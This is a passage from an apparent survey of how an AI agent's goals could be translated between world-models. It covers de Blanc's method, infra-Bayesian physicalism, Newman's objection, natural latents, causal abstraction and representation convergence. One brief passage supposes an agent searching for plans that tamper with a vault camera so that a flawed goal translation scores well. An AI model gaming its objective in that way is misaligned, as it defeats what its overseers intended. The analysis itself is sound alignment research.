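The labels are part of the agent's physical construction, which de Blanc assumes will not change. The paper leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. Even fixed labels can't separate states if the agent could not detect any difference between them. Suppose the old world-model contains two states that differ only in whether a sealed box holds a diamond or a piece of glass, and no action opens the box. Swapping these two states in φ leaves the sum unchanged, so the method could assign the diamond's value to the glass. This is Putnam's permutation argument again, limited to what the agent's sensors and actions leave undetermined.

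De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large world-models, and presents it as a starting point for work on the subject. The method does not yet handle continuous world-models or ones whose time steps differ in length.

### Goals about which computations run

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to avoid translating goals between world-models. They define a goal in terms of which computations the universe carries out, and every world-model implies something about that. They also consider giving each hypothesis about physics its own map to the terms of the goal, but object that this makes some absurd hypotheses too simple. If a hypothesis already contains a definition of paperclips, it takes little extra text to add that a constant of physics will double when all paperclips are red. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would take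 such laws too seriously.

"Infra-Bayesian", the first part of the theory's name, refers to a way of handling uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent's hypotheses are probability distributions, and the agent can go badly wrong if none of them is true, as AIXI-atomic does. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are sets of distributions, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In an interview with AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. A hypothesis can include this fact and imply nothing about the other bits, even if no program could predict them. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the distributions in the set.

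The "physicalism" in infra-Bayesian physicalism is the view that agents are ordinary parts of the physical world. On this view, a computation runs if something physical depends on its result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If that computation never ran anywhere, nobody could have worked out the answer or arranged 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

Kosoy and Appel consider every possible way of assigning results to programs, including wrong ones such as 7 × 9 = 42. The physical facts are compatible with some set α of these assignments. A program counts as running if every assignment in α gives it the same result. The bridge transform uses the agent's joint beliefs about physics and the results of programs to work out which sets α are possible. The goal refers only to α and the results of programs, so the agent can replace atoms with fields in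 its physics without rewriting its goal.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. We can describe the lamp as independent of the output 40% of the time, when it is on with probability 0.75, and as on exactly when the output is 1 the other 60% of the time. The lamp is then on with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if the output is 0, and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if it is 1. The bridge transform therefore allows a probability of at most 0.4 that the program does not run. If the lamp were equally likely to be on for either output, the transform would allow a probability of up to 1 that the program does not run.

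An agent can ask whether the world depends on a program's result only if it leaves open what that result is. A single probability distribution does not work for this because, as Kosoy explains in a comment, it makes more or less every program count as running all the time.

#### Diamonds as computations

An author who wants diamonds first picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as a simple quantum theory of molecules. The relevant programs are those that calculate how a world develops under this theory. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe carries out the calculations for it. The agent may believe in a deeper physics, as long as that physics still carries out the molecular calculations. Unlike AIXI-atomic, the agent therefore has no reason to look for diamonds outside a simulation.

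The author's choice of theory matters because, as Kosoy and Appel point out, definitions of diamond from classical physics and from quantum mechanics may agree in our universe but disagree in others. They regard the choice between the two as a matter of definition. They had not worked out what to do if the theory involves chance.

The approach also seems to count simulated diamonds. If a computer carries out the molecular calculations for a world full of diamonds, then the universe carries them out, which satisfies the goal just as real diamonds would. Ogren sees this as an advantage when the goal is about people, since a person would matter equally in a brain or in a supercomputer. Someone who wanted real diamonds would have a strong reason to reject the theory, or at least to add a condition about where the calculations take place.

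#### More can never be worse

In its original form, the theory restricts which goals an agent can have. The bridge transform can show that a program runs but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Suppose an agent wants to prevent a program that simulates someone in pain, and assigns a loss of 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges each option by its worst case, which is always that the program runs. Every option has a loss of 10, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent it.

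A goal works properly only if running more computations never makes things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rate seeing both at least as highly as seeing either one, and seeing neither as the worst outcome. Under this principle, nothing can be worse than death for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, or worse than the destruction of everything it cares about for an agent that cares about the world. A goal of maximizing diamonds fits the principle, but many human preferences do not.

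Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also argued that an AI with the restricted version of a person's goals would rarely make a bad choice in practice. It might choose badly between the end of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong.

Ogren removes the restriction using mathematics that Kosoy developed. The new "conservative" bridge transform takes the possibilities that the old one allows and starts from those in which as few computations run as possible. A hypothesis can now imply that a certain program does not run, so the agent in the example can compare a loss of 0 with a loss of 10 and act to prevent the pain.

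A drawback of the change is that giving the agent more information can now add new possibilities, which never happened under the old transform. Suppose a world has only one possible physical state and a program outputs 1 or 2. An agent with no idea of the output concludes that the program does not run, because nothing in the world could depend on the output. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program does run, a possibility it had previously excluded.

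Kosoy and Appel considered a repair much like this one in 2021 and expected it to damage an agent's ability to learn. Nobody has shown whether it does. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap, because nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent's choices become nearly as good as those of an agent that knew the truth from the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes working agents that choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, but their goals are not about which computations run.

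## Whether two world-models have one correct translation

De Blanc's method looks for the best-fitting map between two world-models. But a good fit means little if some map would fit equally well between any two world-models. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman noticed this weakness in a theory of Bertrand Russell's in 1928, and researchers trying to work out what neural networks compute have since encountered it too.

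### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that people know the qualities of their own perceptions but only the structure of the events behind them. Physics would then consist of claims such as "some relation among these events has structure W". Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such a claim is almost empty. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, some relation has structure W whenever there are the right number of things.

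Suppose W is a pattern of four things in which one is linked to each of the other three, and those three are not linked to one another. Any four things have a relation with structure W, because we can pick one of them, list the three pairs it forms with the others, and define the relation as "is a pair on this list". We therefore learn from Russell's claim about the four events only that there are four of them.

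Russell could have objected that a list of pairs is not a real relation, but Newman had an answer. If the four things are labelled a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a label from a different alphabet" connects a with each of the others and connects nothing else, and its definition doesn't list any pairs. The same method turns any list of pairs into a relation that can be defined without listing them.

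It would not help to say that physics is about the important relation with structure W. All the candidates have the same structure, and on Russell's theory nobody knows anything else about them that could make one more important. "Importance" would have to be a basic quality of the world that nobody could analyse, which Newman thought absurd. (Lewis's natural properties come close to accepting it.)

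Newman's objection is weaker if some words keep their ordinary meaning. A theory whose observation words have fixed meanings must also fit what people observe, so *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) treats it as a confusion to think that Newman reduced such a theory to a claim about how many things there are. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis goes further and argues that knowledge of structure is informative anyway.

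Translations between world-models have the same problem. Suppose an agent's world-model has 1,000 internal states, and the agent's author lists 1,000 situations, some with a diamond and some without. Under any one-to-one map between the situations and the states, the agent "represents" diamonds in some sense, whatever its states do. De Blanc's fixed sensor and action labels rule out many bad maps but not all, and they don't specify how complicated a map may be.

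### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for concepts that are guaranteed to translate from one world-model to another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variables Bob uses.

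The answer depends on two conditions, which apply to data that comes in at least two parts:

- Mediation: once the variable is known, the parts are independent, so one part gives no further information about another. If the data are many rolls of a die, the die's bias mediates between them.
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to recover the variable. If the parts are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because any patch shows it.

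A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the detailed motion of the molecules in this one.

Their theorem is that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent. The proof for two parts, X₁ and X₂, is short:

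1. Alice's variable L is redundant, so she can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree.
2. Bob's variable B mediates, so for any fixed value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The answers calculated from them are therefore independent too.
3. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can take only one value. So each value of B goes with a single value of L, and L is a function of B.

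For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. This is allowed because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't add anything about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Bob's variable is natural as well, each agent can recover the other's variable.

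The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the data, that they divide the data into the same parts, and that each agent's latent variables account for all of the dependence between those parts. It doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many kinds of data don't have one.

#### A coin flipped in two batches

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, which they measure in bits. (The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.) In their example, Carol starts out thinking that her coin is equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 1. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads or tails, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

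The bias mediates exactly, since the batches are independent once Carol knows it. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. The two majorities may differ if the bias is close to 1/2. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, and Carol gives a probability of about 0.06 to a bias that close to 1/2. In those cases she has roughly one bit of uncertainty, so her average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits.

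The theorem's bound is twice this error, so the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The same bound holds for anyone who makes the same predictions as Carol and has a latent variable that explains why the batches resemble each other, even if they have never thought of a coin as having a bias.

The majority is not a natural latent. If Carol knows only that most flips were heads, the batches are still dependent, because 900 heads in the first would lead her to expect about 900 in the second. The bias is a better candidate because either batch gives a good estimate of it. If it is 0.7, each batch will usually contain between 670 and 730 heads. Carol still has to round the estimate coarsely enough that the two batches don't often give different answers, but then the rounded figure leaves some of the dependence between them unexplained.

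Whether the bias is natural also depends on how the data is divided into parts. The bias can't be recovered from a single flip, so it is far from natural if each flip counts as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping the data into large batches.

#### Diamonds and rare cases

Natural latents could explain why an agent would have a concept of carbon and not one of carbon\*, the contrived property that covers tested carbon and untested silicon. Suppose that every stone is pure carbon or pure silicon, and that the data are chemical tests of a stone's two halves. Carbon meets the two conditions for a natural latent, because either test shows whether the stone is carbon, and once we know that, the tests are independent apart from measurement error. Carbon\* fails both. Neither test shows whether anyone had tested the stone before the agent received its goal, so neither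 shows whether it is carbon\*. And if we know only that the stone is carbon\*, it may be carbon or silicon, so the result for one half still tells us about the other. This reason for preferring carbon comes from the data, unlike an appeal to importance.

The guarantee is limited because it concerns only average error. Suppose a translation of "the diamond is in the vault" is perfect except when a thief tampers with the camera, which happens one time in a thousand. In those cases, the translation is no better than a guess. Its average error is only about 0.001 bits. But an agent searching for plans that score well may find ones that involve tampering with the camera, which would make the rare case common.

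### Any algorithm in any network

Alice is guaranteed that some function recovers her variable from Bob's, but there is no limit on how complicated that function can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this freedom can allow in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm.

One of their algorithms completes sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". It works out whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network does the same, researchers look for a map from the network's hidden state (the numbers in one of its layers) to new coordinates, some of which are supposed to encode who the giver is. They run the network on the mango sentence, replace those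 coordinates with the ones from a sentence in which the first person gives, convert the result back into a hidden state and let the network finish. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The map's score is the percentage of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

This looks much more demanding than finding a correlation, because the map has to predict what happens when somebody interferes with the network. Yet Sutter and colleagues prove that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map gets a perfect score, under these assumptions:

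- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the exact input can be recovered from a hidden state, a map can recover it and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can select a hidden state that happens to produce the right answer. Such a map contains the algorithm, much as Newman's list of pairs contains the structure that somebody claimed to find in the world. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

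#### Maps for networks that know nothing

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. For the sentence task, they used smaller Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but a non-linear map still matched the algorithm to them. On untrained models, whose parameters are random, the maps scored 100% at every size tested.

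The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map, an eight-layer network, scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, so its score does not show when the model learned the task.

A second task used a small network that receives four lists of numbers, paired as the first two and the last two. It has to give one answer if the lists match in both pairs or in neither, and the other answer if they match in only one. On an untrained network, the most complex map scored over 80%.

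Restricting the maps recovers some of the information lost with complex ones. A linear map that can only rotate or reflect the space of hidden states scores almost perfectly on the 410-million-parameter model only when the model is fully trained, and its score roughly follows the model's performance. On the second task, the intermediate steps become hard to find with linear maps in the network's third layer, whereas non-linear maps do almost equally well in all three layers.

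Linear maps can mislead too. They sometimes score higher on the task than the network does, which suggests that they have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers who allow only linear maps may also miss some concepts, because there is evidence that networks encode some of them non-linearly. But if researchers allow non-linear maps, a match may mean nothing, and they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Their results incline them to think that networks encode information linearly, but they can't give a formal reason for it.

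The second assumption also affects how useful natural latents are. If a network's hidden state reveals its whole input, every function of the input is recoverable from that state, whether or not the function is a natural latent, so the theorem about Alice and Bob adds nothing. The theorem is more useful for agents that have to compress their data, because however much they discard, any variable that still explains the dependence between the parts must contain the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to represent natural latents, though they present this as an intuition, not a theorem.

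### Whether separately trained networks agree

If different networks developed similar internal representations, a simple map between them might be enough. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reviews two of the reasons researchers have given for expecting this convergence. Training seems to favour simple representations, and fewer representations work well across many tasks than on a single task.

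Huh's team ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through a vision model and their captions through a language model. For each image-caption pair, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Several papers from 2026 have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise automatically as networks get wider, and that the best match between any two layers looks better when there are more layers to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then measure the score the same procedure gives. After the correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to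 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), the most recent of these measurements, finds agreement beyond close neighbours. For each model, it joins all 1,024 items into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length, then compares which links two models share. All 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than chance would predict, and larger models generally agreed more. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match closely, less than 6% of the original score remained. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank.

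A collection of 1,024 items is too small to test fine distinctions, because an item's nearest neighbour may not be much like it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more items. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

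Koepke and colleagues still found agreement between vision and language models when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the text is not the whole explanation. The study by You and colleagues used the original 1,024 items, so its results don't answer this criticism.

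Language models also become less alike as they go from reading a question to answering it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 of them on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state begins to show whether its answer will be right, and 0.274 in the layers after. The 0.875 is not good evidence of convergence, because Usama and Chang did not apply a correction like Gröger's, and in another comparison untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). The drop is harder to dismiss because it occurs within the same networks.

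These results suggest that broad categories can be translated fairly safely between models that learn from the same kind of data. They are less encouraging for a goal that an agent will pursue as far as it can, because such a goal may depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between a diamond and a very good imitation. The results also measure average similarity across whole representations, but a goal needs only a few concepts, which could match better or worse than the average.

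### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth expects the match to be good for most human concepts. This fits what alignment researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had written that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth argues that if Yudkowsky is right, an AI can't reliably follow instructions or care about people, because its language has no short and faithful translation of what people mean. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

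Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than his earlier statement. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a category an AI may lack if it has nothing like effort, because ease is not part of the environment. He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are both heavily reflective.

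One commenter objected that an AI that predicts human behaviour well would need to represent human values, because those values affect what people do. That seems right, so a concept can be reflective for people and still be part of the environment for an AI. But the AI would have the concept only as part of its model of people, and the commenter agreed that this gives no reason to expect the AI to share the values.

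Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any chosen target, even if a good translation exists. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

Natural latents fit Yudkowsky's distinction fairly well. Every piece of a stone shows what the stone is made of, so both men should expect an AI to have a usable concept of diamond. It is much less clear how to divide the world into parts that would each show what a person would value after long reflection. We can't yet tell from the measurements which man is right, because they compare networks with one another on pictures, captions and exam questions, and both men are talking about the concepts of much more capable systems.

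### What could justify a limit on maps

Without some limit on which translations are allowed, the search for one will nearly always succeed, so its success will show nothing. The reason for a limit has to come from the agent or the data. An author can't justify it on the grounds that it yields the translation they hoped for, since that would again be choosing the "important" relation.

The method should fail when there is nothing to find. Gröger and colleagues test for this by shuffling the captions, and Sutter and colleagues by using untrained networks. A type of map that finds the diamond concept in a network with random parameters is too permissive. Linear maps do better on this test than complex ones, which is a reason to prefer them even if networks don't encode everything linearly.

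The map should also work on cases that weren't used to choose it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low. The map had apparently memorized something about the names rather than learned how the network represents the giver. If a map is used to translate a goal, the new cases should include strange ones, such as faked camera footage, although people can check the map only on cases where they have another way to know the truth.

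Finally, the map should pick out information that the agent uses. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal state whether its answer would be right, then applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But deleting the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. A translation that finds "diamond" in a part of the agent that has no effect on its plans would be little use to the author. This requirement may be the best argument for linear maps. A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that a linear map can find in the layer before. The argument doesn't extend to what later layers recover after several non-linear steps, so a limit justified in this way should depend on the network's design.

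More than one map may pass all these tests. If the maps agree in every situation the agent could bring about, the author doesn't need to know which is correct. If they disagree about a situation, the author can examine it and decide, as they would have to for a diamond made of carbon-14, but the disagreement is dangerous if nobody thinks to examine that situation.
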